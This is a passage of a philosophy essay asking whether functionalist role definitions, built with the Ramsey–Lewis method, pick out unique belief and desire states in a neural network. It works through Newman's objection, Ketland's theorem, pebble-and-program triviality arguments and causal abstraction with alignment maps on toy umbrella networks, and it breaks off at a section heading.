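# Whether role definitions pick out unique belief and desire states in a neural network

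## Defining belief and desire by their roles

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its role, whatever it is made of. A state's role consists of the stimuli that cause it, the other states it helps to produce, and the behaviour that results. On this view a human being, a Martian or a computer could have beliefs, provided that something inside it has the right role. Philosophers developed functionalism in the last third of the twentieth century, mostly with people in mind, but it has an obvious application to artificial neural networks, because anyone with a copy of a network can read every number inside it. If beliefs and desires are whatever states play certain roles, it ought to be possible to look for them in a network.

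Many ways of dividing up a network's internal states may fit the roles that define belief and desire, most of them artificial. The definition would then not determine which one picks out the belief. Whether this happens depends on exactly what the definition requires, and its form was shaped by an old problem about belief and desire.

### Why neither can go first

Behaviourists hoped to define each mental state by itself, as a tendency to behave in some way. Believing that it will rain might be a tendency to take an umbrella. In a typical counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that rain is coming but leaves his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. Definitions of desire fail in the same way. Ned Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that a person can want a goal and have no tendency to do what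 would achieve it, because she does not know that it would.

The natural repair is to let each definition mention the other state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held kind of theory treats desire as a disposition to act. In its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, describes a well-established notion of belief on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Each definition is sensible, but together they are circular because each relies on the other. The circularity also shows up in practice. A neighbour who walks out into drizzle without an umbrella may not have noticed the rain or may not mind getting wet, and her behaviour on that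 one occasion fits either explanation.

### The Ramsey–Lewis method

The solution came from the philosophy of science. Frank Ramsey had noticed that replacing a theory's new terms with variables preserves everything the theory implies in the old vocabulary. David Lewis turned this into a method for defining terms, first for theoretical terms in general in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), and then for mental terms in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

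Lewis introduces the method of defining terms by their roles with a story that a detective tells in a drawing room. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard the names X, Y and Z before, but everyone can follow the story because it describes what the three did. If it turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard. The story sets out roles, and the three suspects who fill them are its *realizers*. Lewis suggests that commonsense psychology works as if it were a story of this kind about inner states.

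A very small neural network with two inputs can illustrate the method. Input x1 is on when the network detects rain, and x2 is on when it has an instruction to keep dry. Two hidden units lie between the inputs and the output; b copies x1, and d copies x2. The output, "take umbrella", is on when b and d are both on.

| Rain seen (x1) | Instructed to keep dry (x2) | b | d | Take umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
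| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Step one: write the theory as a single sentence.** The folk theory of this network has three clauses, joined by "and":

- F1. Seeing rain produces the belief that it is raining, and without rain seen the belief is absent.
- F2. An instruction to keep dry produces the desire to stay dry, and without the instruction the desire is absent.
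- F3. The belief and the desire together produce taking the umbrella, and if either is absent the umbrella stays behind.

For real people, the sentence would be very long. Lewis would build it from the platitudes about perception, mental states and action that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. He would require most of them to be true, but not all.

**Step two is to separate the terms to be defined from the terms already understood.** Lewis calls the former T-terms and the latter O-terms. An O-term is any word whose meaning was clear before the theory was introduced, such as "causes"; it need not be observational. Here the T-terms are "the belief that it is raining" and "the desire to stay dry", and the O-terms are those for the inputs, the output and causation. Ordinary descriptions of behaviour often assume facts about the agent's psychology. Lewis's *Reduction of Mind*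 (1994) gives the example of kicking a ball to a teammate, which assumes a good deal about what the player wanted and believed. If "take umbrella" meant a deliberate act, the definitions would be circular again. In the toy network it means only that the output unit is on, and "rain seen" means only that x1 is on.

**Step three: replace the T-terms with variables.** Write A ⇒ B for "A's being on causes B to be on, and B would be off if A were off". Putting P for the belief and Q for the desire, and saying that such things exist, gives the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory:

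∃P ∃Q [ (x1 ⇒ P) and (x2 ⇒ Q) and (P and Q both on ⇒ umbrella) ]

In words, the definition is that there are two states: rain switches on one, the instruction switches on the other, and together they switch on the umbrella output. The definition no longer contains any mental words. The "would be off" half matters as much as the other half. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, observes that someone who shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice could, after the fact, pair its successive physical conditions with the states of a counting machine. To be such a machine, the bucket would also have to have gone into the right states if the inputs had been different.

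**Step four: add that exactly one pair fits.** Abbreviate the bracketed formula as T[P, Q]. The *modified Ramsey sentence* is then:

∃P ∃Q ∀P′ ∀Q′ ( T[P′, Q′] if and only if P′ = P and Q′ = Q )

The claim is that exactly one pair of states, P and Q, fits the role definitions. This is stronger than "There is exactly one P for which there is exactly one Q", which would also be true if p1 fitted with q1 alone while p2 fitted with both q1 and q2, making three pairs.

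The fifth step is to read off the definitions. The belief that it is raining is the first member of the only pair that satisfies T, and the desire to stay dry is the second. Lewis calls this sort of joint definition a package deal. The definition of belief still mentions a second state, as the example of Gene's singing requires, but it isn't circular, because it identifies that state only by its causes and effects and never uses the word "desire".

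If the candidates are the two hidden units, there are four ways to assign them to P and Q, and only the one with b as the belief and d as the desire satisfies the definition. Assigning b to both roles fails F2, because the instruction does not switch b on. Assigning d to both fails F1, and swapping the two units fails both F1 and F2.

None of this means the toy has beliefs. Block describes a Coke machine with two internal states, which he labels "dime-desire" and "nickel-desire", and says no functionalist would credit it with wanting anything. The same is true of the toy. Three clauses are a poor substitute for commonsense psychology, but with only three, one can check every candidate by hand.

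### What counts as a state in a trained network

The candidates were obvious in the toy network because someone designed it with a unit for each job, but trained networks are not built that way. A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. For the umbrella output, both weights can be 1, and the unit comes on if the total exceeds 1.5. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large language model has billions, to bring the outputs closer to the target outputs. The weights then stay fixed while the network runs, but the *activations*, the numbers that the units take on, vary with the input. We would therefore have to look among the activations for a belief that comes and goes with the evidence, although the weights determine what any activation causes.

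Training rewards correct outputs, whether or not each unit has a distinct role. Suppose it had produced a different umbrella network, with hidden units h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, and an output that turns on when h1 exceeds 1.5. This network would behave the same as the original in all four cases, but neither hidden unit would be the belief. For example, when h1 is 1, there is either rain without an instruction or an instruction without rain.

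The belief is still present, though, because half the sum of h1 and h2 is 1 exactly when rain is seen. Similarly, half their difference (h1 minus h2) is 1 exactly when the instruction is present. The two activations can be plotted as a point on a plane, with h1 along one axis and h2 along the other. For a layer of a thousand units, the plane becomes a thousand-dimensional space, called *activation space*. A weighted sum of activations, such as half of h1 plus half of h2, measures how far the point lies along some *direction* in that space. In this network, belief and desire are directions, each spread over both units, and they also pass the causal test. If the network is given rain and an instruction, and the activations are then shifted so that the belief reading drops to 0 while the desire reading stays at 1, h1 falls to 1 and the umbrella output turns off.

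So a candidate state may be one unit, a group of units, or a pattern across many units. It could also be a more complicated function of the activations than a weighted sum. The Ramsey sentence doesn't restrict the candidates, because its variables P and Q range over whatever we allow to count as a state. Only one of the four assignments above survived, in part because we considered only single units.

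### Which state, which content, and whether there is one at all

Which state fills a role is a separate question from what that state is about, though the two are easy to confuse. In the toy example, identifying b as the belief state does not settle its content, which might be that it is raining or that the street is getting wet. Replacing "the belief that it is raining" with P removed the content along with the word "belief", and F1 to F3 do not restore it.

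If a creature can have many beliefs, nobody could list every possible one with its own role. Such a list would also miss the connection between believing that John loves Mary and believing that Mary loves John. Lewis therefore treats belief as a single relation between people and propositions, just as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) extends this comparison in its reconstruction of Lewis. On this reconstruction, contents are labels that an interpreter attaches to states to keep track of their causal roles, much as we use numbers to keep track of how hot things are. Principles of fit tie the labels to causes and behaviour. Two people could then agree on every internal state of a network but disagree about the labels. They could also agree that the network believes it is raining but disagree about which of its states is that belief.

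Elliott also stresses that Lewis often took the whole system of beliefs and desires as the unit, because common sense gives little guidance on how it divides into separate states. In the toy case, that would mean first looking for four total states, one for each row of the table, and then asking whether each splits into a b part and a d part. F1 to F3 are explicit enough to supply that division, but commonsense psychology may not be.

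A network may contain nothing that fills the roles. Take a third umbrella network with a single hidden unit that comes on only when x1 and x2 are both on, and an output that copies it. Its behaviour matches every row of the table. But no state between input and output responds to rain regardless of the instruction, so nothing there meets F1, and the folk theory is false of this network. The role definition has the advantage of distinguishing the three networks, which a behaviourist would have to treat alike. A state need not fill its role perfectly, since Lewis lets a term name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, provided it comes near enough. A unit that tracked rain on 99 inputs out of 100 would presumably qualify.

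### Why the method needs exactly one realizer

Role functionalists identify a belief with the higher-level property of having some state that plays the belief role, whereas realizer functionalists, including Lewis, identify it with the state that plays that role. Both allow different realizers in different creatures, which is not a problem here, but two realizers in one system at the same time would be. Functionalists ordinarily rule this out by requiring, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that the definitions be uniquely satisfied in each individual.

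The reason lies in the argument that Lewis wants the definitions to support. By definition, the belief is *the* occupant of a certain role. Investigation shows that neural state N is the occupant of that role. Therefore the belief is N. Now suppose that N1 and N2 are different states and both occupy the role. The same reasoning would make the belief identical with each of them, and so make them identical with each other, which they are not. "The occupant" has gone the way of "the moon of Mars", a phrase that fails to single anything out because Mars has two. (Lewis first held that in such a case the term names nothing, and later leaned towards calling it ambiguous.)

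Deleting F1 and F2 from the toy theory is enough to give it more than one realization. The remaining clause, F3, requires only that two states jointly produce the umbrella response, so b and d satisfy it in either order, and the theory no longer determines which of them is the belief. Only F1 and F2, which tie the states to inputs, distinguished the two. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis makes the general point that a stronger theory runs less risk of having several realizations and more risk of having none. He claims only that scientists may reasonably hope their theories will not have several, not that a good theory never could.

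Applying the method to a network relies on the hope that only one set of states fits the roles. Lewis distinguishes a weak premise, that certain states realize the theory, from a strong one, that they and no others do. The weak premise is enough to identify those states as beliefs and desires only for someone who already accepts that the theory is true of the system and that nothing else in the system realizes it. Most of us accept this about people, but it is the point in dispute for a trained network. A researcher who finds two directions that fit the roles of belief and desire therefore still needs a reason to think that nothing else in the network fits them.

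## Newman's objection to purely structural definitions

The mathematician Max Newman (1928) showed in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that when a definition specifies how things are related but leaves open what the relations are, something other than the intended thing nearly always fits it. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's account of physics, not a theory of mind, but a Ramsey sentence can also be a definition of this kind, depending on which words one replaces with variables. If Lewis's definitions are of this kind, functionalism may add almost nothing to the behaviourism it was meant to replace.

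### Russell's claim about structure

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but only the structure of the world that causes them. Newman began by explaining what it means for two systems to have the same structure. Suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between two dots whenever the two people know each other. Although people are nothing like dots, the map has the same structure as the group, because we can pair each person with one dot so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots.

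If we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we can claim only that some relation R gives it a certain structure W. Newman objected that this is true of any collection with the right number of members.

The proof is short. Let A be a set with a relation R on it, and let B be any other set of the same size. Because the sizes match, there is a one-to-one map f that pairs each member of A with a member of B and leaves nothing over. Now define a relation S on B by the following rule:

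S holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when R holds between x and y.

The map f is then the pairing that "same structure" requires, so B under S has the structure of A under R. The proof uses only the size of B. If B is larger than A, the construction works on a part of B. The proof assumes that any set of pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary, but Russell himself defined relations this way.

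Newman thought this result was fatal because some structural claims are plainly discoveries. One was "matter consists of atoms", which he compared to the claim that the London Underground consists of stations, each with its own layout, joined in a network. Physicists had to look for evidence of atoms, but on Russell's account they would only have needed to know how many things there are. Demopoulos and Friedman likewise conclude in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (1985) that we discover the world's structure rather than stipulate it.

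### Four events and a relation

Newman's illustration uses four events, and it is easily adapted to pain. On a very simple theory, pain causes three other events: pulling the hand away, shouting, and becoming ready to tell people that one is in pain. The structure is a centre with three arrows leading out of it. If we keep only this structure, we define pain as the event at the centre of some relation that runs from one of the four events to each of the others and holds between no other pairs.

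Four different relations on these events have this structure, one for each choice of centre, because rearranging the three outer events leaves the relation unchanged. In one of them, the shout is at the centre, with arrows to the pain, the withdrawal and the readiness to report. All four events therefore fit the definition of pain equally well.

The relation with the shout at its centre is only a list of pairs. Newman called such relations "fictitious", meaning that their only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. Excluding fictitious relations does not solve the problem. If we label the shout with a Latin letter and the other three events with Greek ones, the relation "x has a Latin label and y has a Greek one" holds between exactly the pairs on the list, and it is not fictitious in this sense. (Newman's version was "denoted by letters of different alphabets",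 which gives lines without arrows.) To exclude this relation as trivial, Russell would have needed a way to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do that for relations about which we know nothing except where they hold.

His way out was to admit that we know at least one relation directly, which he called causal proximity. The claim that unperceived events have a certain structure under *that* relation is substantial, but anyone who makes it has given up the view that we know only structure. Russell wrote to Newman that his own statements were "either false or trivial" as they stood, and that he had always assumed a continuity in space and time between perceptions and the rest of the world. How Russell saw the challenge is less clear than this suggests, since Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not"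 is missing from the letter.

### Ketland's theorem

Unlike the pain example, a functionalist's definition would mention shouting and withdrawing the hand by name, so nobody could put the shout in the place of the pain. This rules out fewer candidates for the pain than one might expect. Suppose the definition requires some state X to bear some relation R to the withdrawal, the shout and the readiness to report. Any state can be X, because R can be just the three pairs formed by X and each of these.

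Demopoulos and Friedman's general point is that if a theory is consistent and all its purely observational consequences are true, then its Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of logic or set theory, provided there are enough things in the world. Jeffrey Ketland made this claim precise and corrected it slightly in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004).

He divides the world into observable and unobservable things, and sorts relations into three kinds. *Observational* relations hold among observable things, *theoretical* relations hold among unobservable things, and *mixed* relations link the two. In forming the Ramsey sentence he keeps the words for observational relations and replaces the words for theoretical and mixed relations with variables. These variables range over every relation on the things in question, arbitrary lists included. A *model* of a theory is any collection of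 things and relations, possibly a purely mathematical one, of which the theory is true. Two definitions follow:

- A model is *empirically correct* if its observable part has the same structure as the real observable world.
- A model is *T-cardinality correct* if it contains as many unobservable things as the real world does.

The theorem is that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that is empirically correct and T-cardinality correct.

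One direction is easy. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations among real things satisfy the theory, and the real world together with those relations is a model of the required kind.

For the other direction, we assume there is such a model. We can pair its observable things with the real ones so that the observational relations match, because the model is empirically correct. We can pair its unobservable things with the real ones in any way at all, because the numbers are equal. We then carry every theoretical and mixed relation across these pairings by Newman's rule. The real world, with the relations carried over, has the same structure as the model, so the theory is true of it and the Ramsey sentence is true. Newman's objection depends on the second pairing, which constrains only the number of unobservable things.

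Demopoulos and Friedman's argument needs a correction, because a theory's observational consequences can all be true even when it has no empirically correct model. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* cites an example from Johan van Benthem. Let the observable things be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and take a theory with three claims: something is T; 0 is not T; and if a number is not T, neither is the next one. Working up from 0, the last two claims rule out every number, so no set of these numbers satisfies all three claims and the Ramsey sentence is false. Yet the theory is consistent, and everything it implies about the numbers in first-order terms, without mentioning T, is true. Exceptions of this kind need an infinite domain, so they help little against Newman's objection when a network has a finite number of units.

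### From physics to belief and desire

The argument that functionalism collapses into behaviourism applies this theorem to psychology:

1. Functionalism characterises mental states completely by their relations to inputs, to behaviour and to one another.
2. The Ramsey sentence of a psychological theory captures that characterisation in full.
3. Inputs and behaviour are the observable part of the theory, mental states are the unobservable part, and the causal relations between the two are mixed. Forming the Ramsey sentence means replacing both the mental terms and the mixed ones with variables.
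4. By Ketland's theorem, the resulting sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the facts about inputs and behaviour and contains the right number of mental states.
5. Functionalism therefore amounts to behaviourism plus a count of mental states.

The umbrella network shows what the third premise does. Replace "switches on" with a variable R and "jointly switch on" with a variable S, and keep the four rows of the table as the observable part of the theory. The rest of the Ramsey sentence is then:

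∃P ∃Q ∃R ∃S [ R(x1, P) and R(x2, Q) and S(P, Q, umbrella) ]

When the arrows meant causation, only one of the four ways of assigning the hidden units b and d to P and Q satisfied the definition, but now all four do. For example, d is the belief and b is the desire if R consists of the pairs (x1, d) and (x2, b).

The network with a single hidden unit also satisfies the role definition, since that unit can be both P and Q. Requiring the belief and the desire to be different states would not exclude it, because the definition would then need only a second unobserved thing, and one of the network's weights could be that thing. The role definition was supposed to distinguish networks that behave alike, but it can now do so only by counting their parts.

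### Keeping the word "causes"

Lewis would reject the third premise. Ketland's example shows how much depends on which words one replaces. Max Born is a grandfather of Olivia Newton-John. If we replace the relation with a variable, we get "Max Born bears some relation to Olivia Newton-John", which has almost no content. If we keep the relation and replace his name instead, we get "Someone is a grandfather of Olivia Newton-John", which narrows the candidates to two men.

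Lewis's method likewise replaces the names of mental states but keeps "causes", which is an O-term like the words for inputs and outputs that Block mentions in *Troubles with Functionalism*. In the umbrella network, d then again fails to be the belief because rain does not switch it on, and no list of pairs can change that.

A defender of the objection could insist that "causes" is partly a mixed term and so must be removed. Ketland's framework does treat such words this way. A thumb is part of a hand, blood cells are parts of a thumb, and molecules are parts of blood cells, but the framework has to treat these as three separate relations, depending on which of the things we can observe. Ketland himself finds this artificial. "Causes" would split in the same way. A match causing a flame, a pinprick causing pain and one thought causing another would fall under three different words, and only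 the first would keep its meaning. I see no reason for a functionalist to accept this.

One compromise is to keep the mixed terms and replace only the purely theoretical ones. Ketland proves that the Ramsey sentence then requires a model that also matches the mixed facts, but that its claims about relations among unobservable things still constrain only how many such things there are. This would be enough for the umbrella network, because neither hidden unit acts on the other, but not for a psychology in which beliefs cause further beliefs or for a network with many layers. Lewis needs "causes" to keep its meaning everywhere, which his method allows.

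For Russell the same move was expensive. He had claimed that we know *only* structure, and Demopoulos and Friedman complain that he could not simply announce, once the objection was on the table, that we are acquainted with causation after all. Functionalists never made Russell's claim. They want to define mental terms by means of non-mental ones, and causation is non-mental. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, draws the line in the right place: Newman's problem defeats theories on which every non-logical expression gets its reference from a description, but not theories on which a few expressions get theirs in some other way. (Hilary Putnam's related argument asks how any word, "causes" included, comes to refer to one thing and not another, but that is as much a problem for physics as for psychology.)

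The functionalism that Lewis defended was about causes and effects from the start, so requiring the pairing of inputs with outputs to be causal does not abandon it. A critic may reply that this requirement adds something to functionalism, because functions are supposed to characterise mental states fully and a function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. The critic would be right if functionalism were about functions in the mathematical sense.

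Structural realists, who hold that science reveals the structure of the unobservable world, have looked for a similar way to avoid the objection. Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, argue that structural realists need not replace as many predicates with variables as the formal proof assumes, but that related versions of the argument then return. The best defence, in their view, is a richer vocabulary with operators such as "it is physically necessary that". We could then require that rain switches P on as a matter of physical necessity, which an arbitrary list of pairs would not guarantee. The umbrella theory's clause about what *would* happen without rain partly serves the same purpose. Ketland doubts that this approach succeeds for physics. He thinks the only way out is to let the variables range over natural relations alone, which means assuming that some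 relations are natural. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that even with such a restriction the Ramsey sentence is an implausible account of a theory's structural content. Functionalists don't have to settle that last dispute, because they only need a sentence that picks out the belief, not one that captures a theory's whole structure.

Keeping "causes" in the definition fixes the relation but not the things it relates, so P and Q may still range over artificial states. Some philosophers have used such states to argue that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Newman's construction doesn't support that argument, because it relies on invented relations.

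### Trivially true, or false because nothing is unique

The second premise of the collapse argument also needs care, because Ketland's theorem is about the plain Ramsey sentence. Lewis's definitions use the modified Ramsey sentence, which adds that exactly one set of things fits.

One might hope to extend the collapse to modified Ramsey sentences by induction on the number of connectives and quantifiers in a sentence. A simple case is the sentence "Exactly one thing stands in some relation to a pinprick and to a cry of 'ouch'." This sentence could come from a theory of pain, discomfort, reflexes or skin receptors. On this argument, its content is therefore only what those theories share, which is the input, the output and the number of states. Adding another input, output or state would never tie the sentence to one theory, so the same would hold at every level of complexity.

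This argument has the form of an induction, but it is not a complete formal proof because its second step relies on examples and does not show that alternative theories are always available. I think the examples also count against the conclusion they are meant to support. If a pain, a feeling of discomfort and an active skin receptor all stand in *some* relation to the pinprick and the cry, then it is false that exactly one thing does.

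Suppose that the relation words are variables and that P, Q, R and S make the plain sentence for the umbrella network true. If we exchange P with any other unobserved thing, P\*, everywhere, both in the belief's place and inside the relations R and S, then by Newman's rule the new set also satisfies the sentence, but it has a different belief state. So if there are at least two unobserved things, the modified sentence is false whenever the plain sentence is true.

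Rudolf Carnap ran into this problem in 1928, the year of Newman's paper. He wanted to define every scientific concept by structure alone, and his last remaining non-logical term was a relation of remembered similarity between experiences. He proposed to define it as the only relation with a certain structure, but saw that shuffling the experiences would produce other relations with the same structure. Demopoulos and Friedman observe that the claim that only one relation has the structure is never true, while the claim that *some* relation has it may be just a truth of mathematics. Carnap responded by considering only "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that we can experience, and by counting "founded" as a term of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman call it absurd to count "founded" as logical, and they seem to be right.

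The possibilities for the umbrella theory are as follows, assuming that the behaviour matches the table and that there are at least two unobserved things:

| | Plain Ramsey sentence | Modified Ramsey sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Causes" replaced by a variable | True automatically | False automatically |
| "Causes" kept | True if some pair of states has the right causes and effects | True if exactly one pair does |

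For Lewis, then, the top row would not lead to behaviourism, because behaviourists do think that people have beliefs and desires. Lewis first held that the terms name nothing if the modified sentence is false, in which case nobody has beliefs or desires. On his later view, "the belief that it is raining" would be ambiguous between all the unobserved things in the system. The first result seems worse to me than the collapse into behaviourism. A definition that is too easily satisfied implies that some odd systems have beliefs, but this one would imply that nobody does, and logic alone would show this without anyone examining a brain. Lewis's definitions belong in the bottom row, however, where someone has to examine the system to find out whether either sentence is true.

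A role definition can sometimes have several realizers without being defective. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, describes a reading of structural realism on which our knowledge is substantial because we know how the relations among things are structured, though not which things they are. That may satisfy a physicist, but someone looking for a belief in a network wants to know which state it is. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020), which defends unique definitions of Lewis's sort for concepts in physics, allows a milder exception. Many assignments of numbers to lengths fit the same geometry, but they differ only by a change of unit applied to everything at once, and requiring a single assignment would force everyone to use the same unit. Some rival realizers of belief might be harmless in this way. In the umbrella network, we could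 read the belief off b's activation or off twice that activation, and the choice would make no difference. Exchanging b and d would make a difference, because one of them responds to rain and the other to an instruction.

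## Whether the right causal structure excludes artificial assignments

Even if a role definition keeps the word "causes", someone could still assemble an odd state from pieces of a system and call it the belief. The functionalist's natural reply is that a realizer must actually respond to evidence and produce behaviour, and that odd states won't. Philosophers have tested this reply mostly on the related question of when a physical object counts as running a given program.

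### Pebbles and programs

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that by a loose enough standard almost anything runs almost any program. Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a pebble that lies in the sun for four minutes. The pebble is never in quite the same condition twice. Call its conditions in the four minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4. If A is defined as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the pebble goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them would match the steps of WordStar, a word processor.

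Both arguments pair up the states after the event, as someone could with Block's bucket of water, and ignore what would have happened if things had gone differently. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers responded by requiring a system to satisfy the missing conditionals and to have states made up of parts. He described programs as *combinatorial state automata*, machines whose total state is a list of smaller states. In the umbrella network the list would be [b, d]. To run such a program, a system needs a separate part for each item on the list. For every combination of item values and inputs, the parts must also be such that they would move to the next combination and give the output that the program specifies. A program with thirty on–off items has more than a billion combinations, and no ordinary pebble would respond correctly to all of them.

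In *Triviality Arguments against Functionalism* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith found a way around the requirement that a system satisfy the right conditionals. He separates the layer that connects a system to the world, such as sensors and muscles, from the control system, which is everything else that matters to how it functions. He argues that changing only the outer layer could make any sufficiently complex system behave like an intelligent agent.

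Suppose a heater brings a pebble to 40 degrees when there is rain and an instruction to keep dry, 30 degrees for rain alone, 20 for the instruction alone, and 10 for neither. A thermometer attached to the pebble opens an umbrella above 35 degrees. If we define the belief that it is raining as being at 30 or 40 degrees, and the desire to keep dry as being at 20 or 40 degrees, all the conditionals hold. For example, the belief would have been absent if there had been no rain, and cooling the pebble from 40 to 20 degrees removes the belief, leaves the desire and closes the umbrella. Godfrey-Smith adds that new sensors and muscles might change which mental states a system has but should not change whether it has any, which implies that if the equipped pebble has a mind, it had one before the equipment was attached.

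One weakness is that the heater produces most of the behavior. To make a bucket of water behave like a person, the attachments would have to store a suitable response to every possible history, and it is hard to see why they would still count as an outer layer. Chalmers could also object that the pebble has no separate parts for the belief and the desire, since both depend on a single temperature.

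That second objection excludes too much when applied to neural networks, however. One of the earlier umbrella networks had hidden units h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, which spread the belief and the desire over both units. If each state needed its own part, this network would have neither state, even though half of h1 plus half of h2 tracks the rain and helps to open the umbrella. Anyone who wants to count distributed states has to recode the units before looking for the parts, and so has to decide how much recoding to allow.

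### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a precise version of Chalmers's idea, called *causal abstraction*. It compares a network with an algorithm, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An *intervention* overrides the rule for some variable and fixes its value. Suppose that τ translates the network's total states into the algorithm's, and that ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

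τ(the result of running the network under i) = the result of running the algorithm under ω(i).

In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matched interventions does not settle where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is, so this condition is weaker than it looks. A stricter version therefore divides the units into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable and one for the leftover units. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a hand-built network that compares two numbers, x1 and x2. One hidden unit takes the value x1 − x2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a second does the same for x2 − x1. The two units have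 equal activations exactly when the numbers are equal, so together they realize the variable "same".

Training rarely produces such tidy groups, and this is where recoding comes in. An *alignment map* is a reversible function, usually written φ, that turns the activations of a layer into an equal number of new variables. For the network with mixed units, the obvious choice is

φ(h1, h2) = ( (h1 + h2)/2, (h1 − h2)/2 ) = (b, d).

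The experimenter uses φ to recode the activations, then replaces one of the new variables. The map has to be reversible so that she can convert the variables back into activations and run the rest of the network.

The replacement value normally comes from another input, and the procedure is then called an *interchange intervention*. When the network receives an instruction without rain, h1 is 1, h2 is −1 and (b, d) is (0, 1). With rain and no instruction, (b, d) is (1, 0). Copying b from the second case into the first gives (1, 1). Reversing the map gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, and the umbrella opens because h1 exceeds 1.5. The folk theory predicts this result, although neither input alone would have opened the umbrella. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

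Geiger and his coauthors propose this as an account of what it is to run a program. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm abstracts the system, in the stricter sense, after some recoding from a permitted class. This account keeps Chalmers's conditionals and separate variables without requiring separate physical parts, but it makes implementation depend on which recodings are permitted. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is generally more than one alignment map between a given network and a given algorithm. Some of these maps pick out very strange states.

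### A recoded desire

The original umbrella network is small enough to show how a strange state can pass. Its hidden unit b copies the rain input, d copies the instruction, and the umbrella output is on when both are on. Keep b, and replace d with a new variable d′ that is on when b and d have the same value:

d′ = (b if and only if d)

| Rain seen (x1) | Instructed to keep dry (x2) | b | d | d′ | b and d′ | Take umbrella |
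|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The recoding is reversible, because d is on exactly when b and d′ have the same value. The output is also on exactly when b and d′ are both on.

The match also holds under interventions. We can set b and d′ to any values, recover d from them, and run the network. If b is 0, there is no umbrella response, regardless of d. If b is 1, then d equals d′, so the umbrella response occurs exactly when d′ is 1. By the causal test, b and d′ jointly produce the umbrella response just as b and d do.

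An experimenter who switches b off while holding d′ at 1 has to change d as well, so what is described as an intervention on one variable changes two units. A rule against changing two units at once would exclude d′, but it would also exclude the belief in the network with mixed units. To remove that belief and leave the desire in place, an experimenter has to move h1 from 2 to 1 and h2 from 0 to −1.

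The folk theory excludes d′ only through its second clause, F2, which requires that the instruction switches the desire on and that the desire is off without it. In rainy weather d′ satisfies F2, but in dry weather it does the opposite and comes on when there is no instruction. So d′ depends on the evidence about rain as well as on the instruction, which F2 does not allow. If F2 required only that the instruction makes a difference to the desire, d′ would pass, because changing the instruction changes d′ in any weather. Without F1 and F2, the clause about behaviour, F3, allows six assignments, because it is true of any two of b, d and d′ in either order.

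Commonsense psychology probably does not contain a clause as strict as F2, because evidence often changes what people want. For example, someone who wants to go to a café stops wanting to when she hears that it is closed. A defender could make the clause much more plausible by restricting it to basic desires, which are desires for things people want for their own sake. But to apply the restricted clause to a network, we would need a way to tell which of its states are basic desires before we had found its desires.

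Geiger and his coauthors construct a more striking case with the same recoding. A puzzle has four items in two pairs, and the answer is yes if both pairs contain matching items or neither does. In one circuit, gate B1 is on when the first pair matches, gate B2 is on when the second pair matches, and the output is on when B1 and B2 agree. In another circuit, D1 is on when the first pair matches, D2 computes the answer from all four items, and the output copies D2. Nothing in the second circuit depends on D1. Yet if we keep D1 and replace D2 with (D1 if and only if D2), we get exactly the first circuit, where the gate that had no effects is now one of two joint causes of the answer. To change B1 alone in the second circuit, an experimenter has to change D1 and also make D2 respond only to the second pair.

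### Any algorithm in any network

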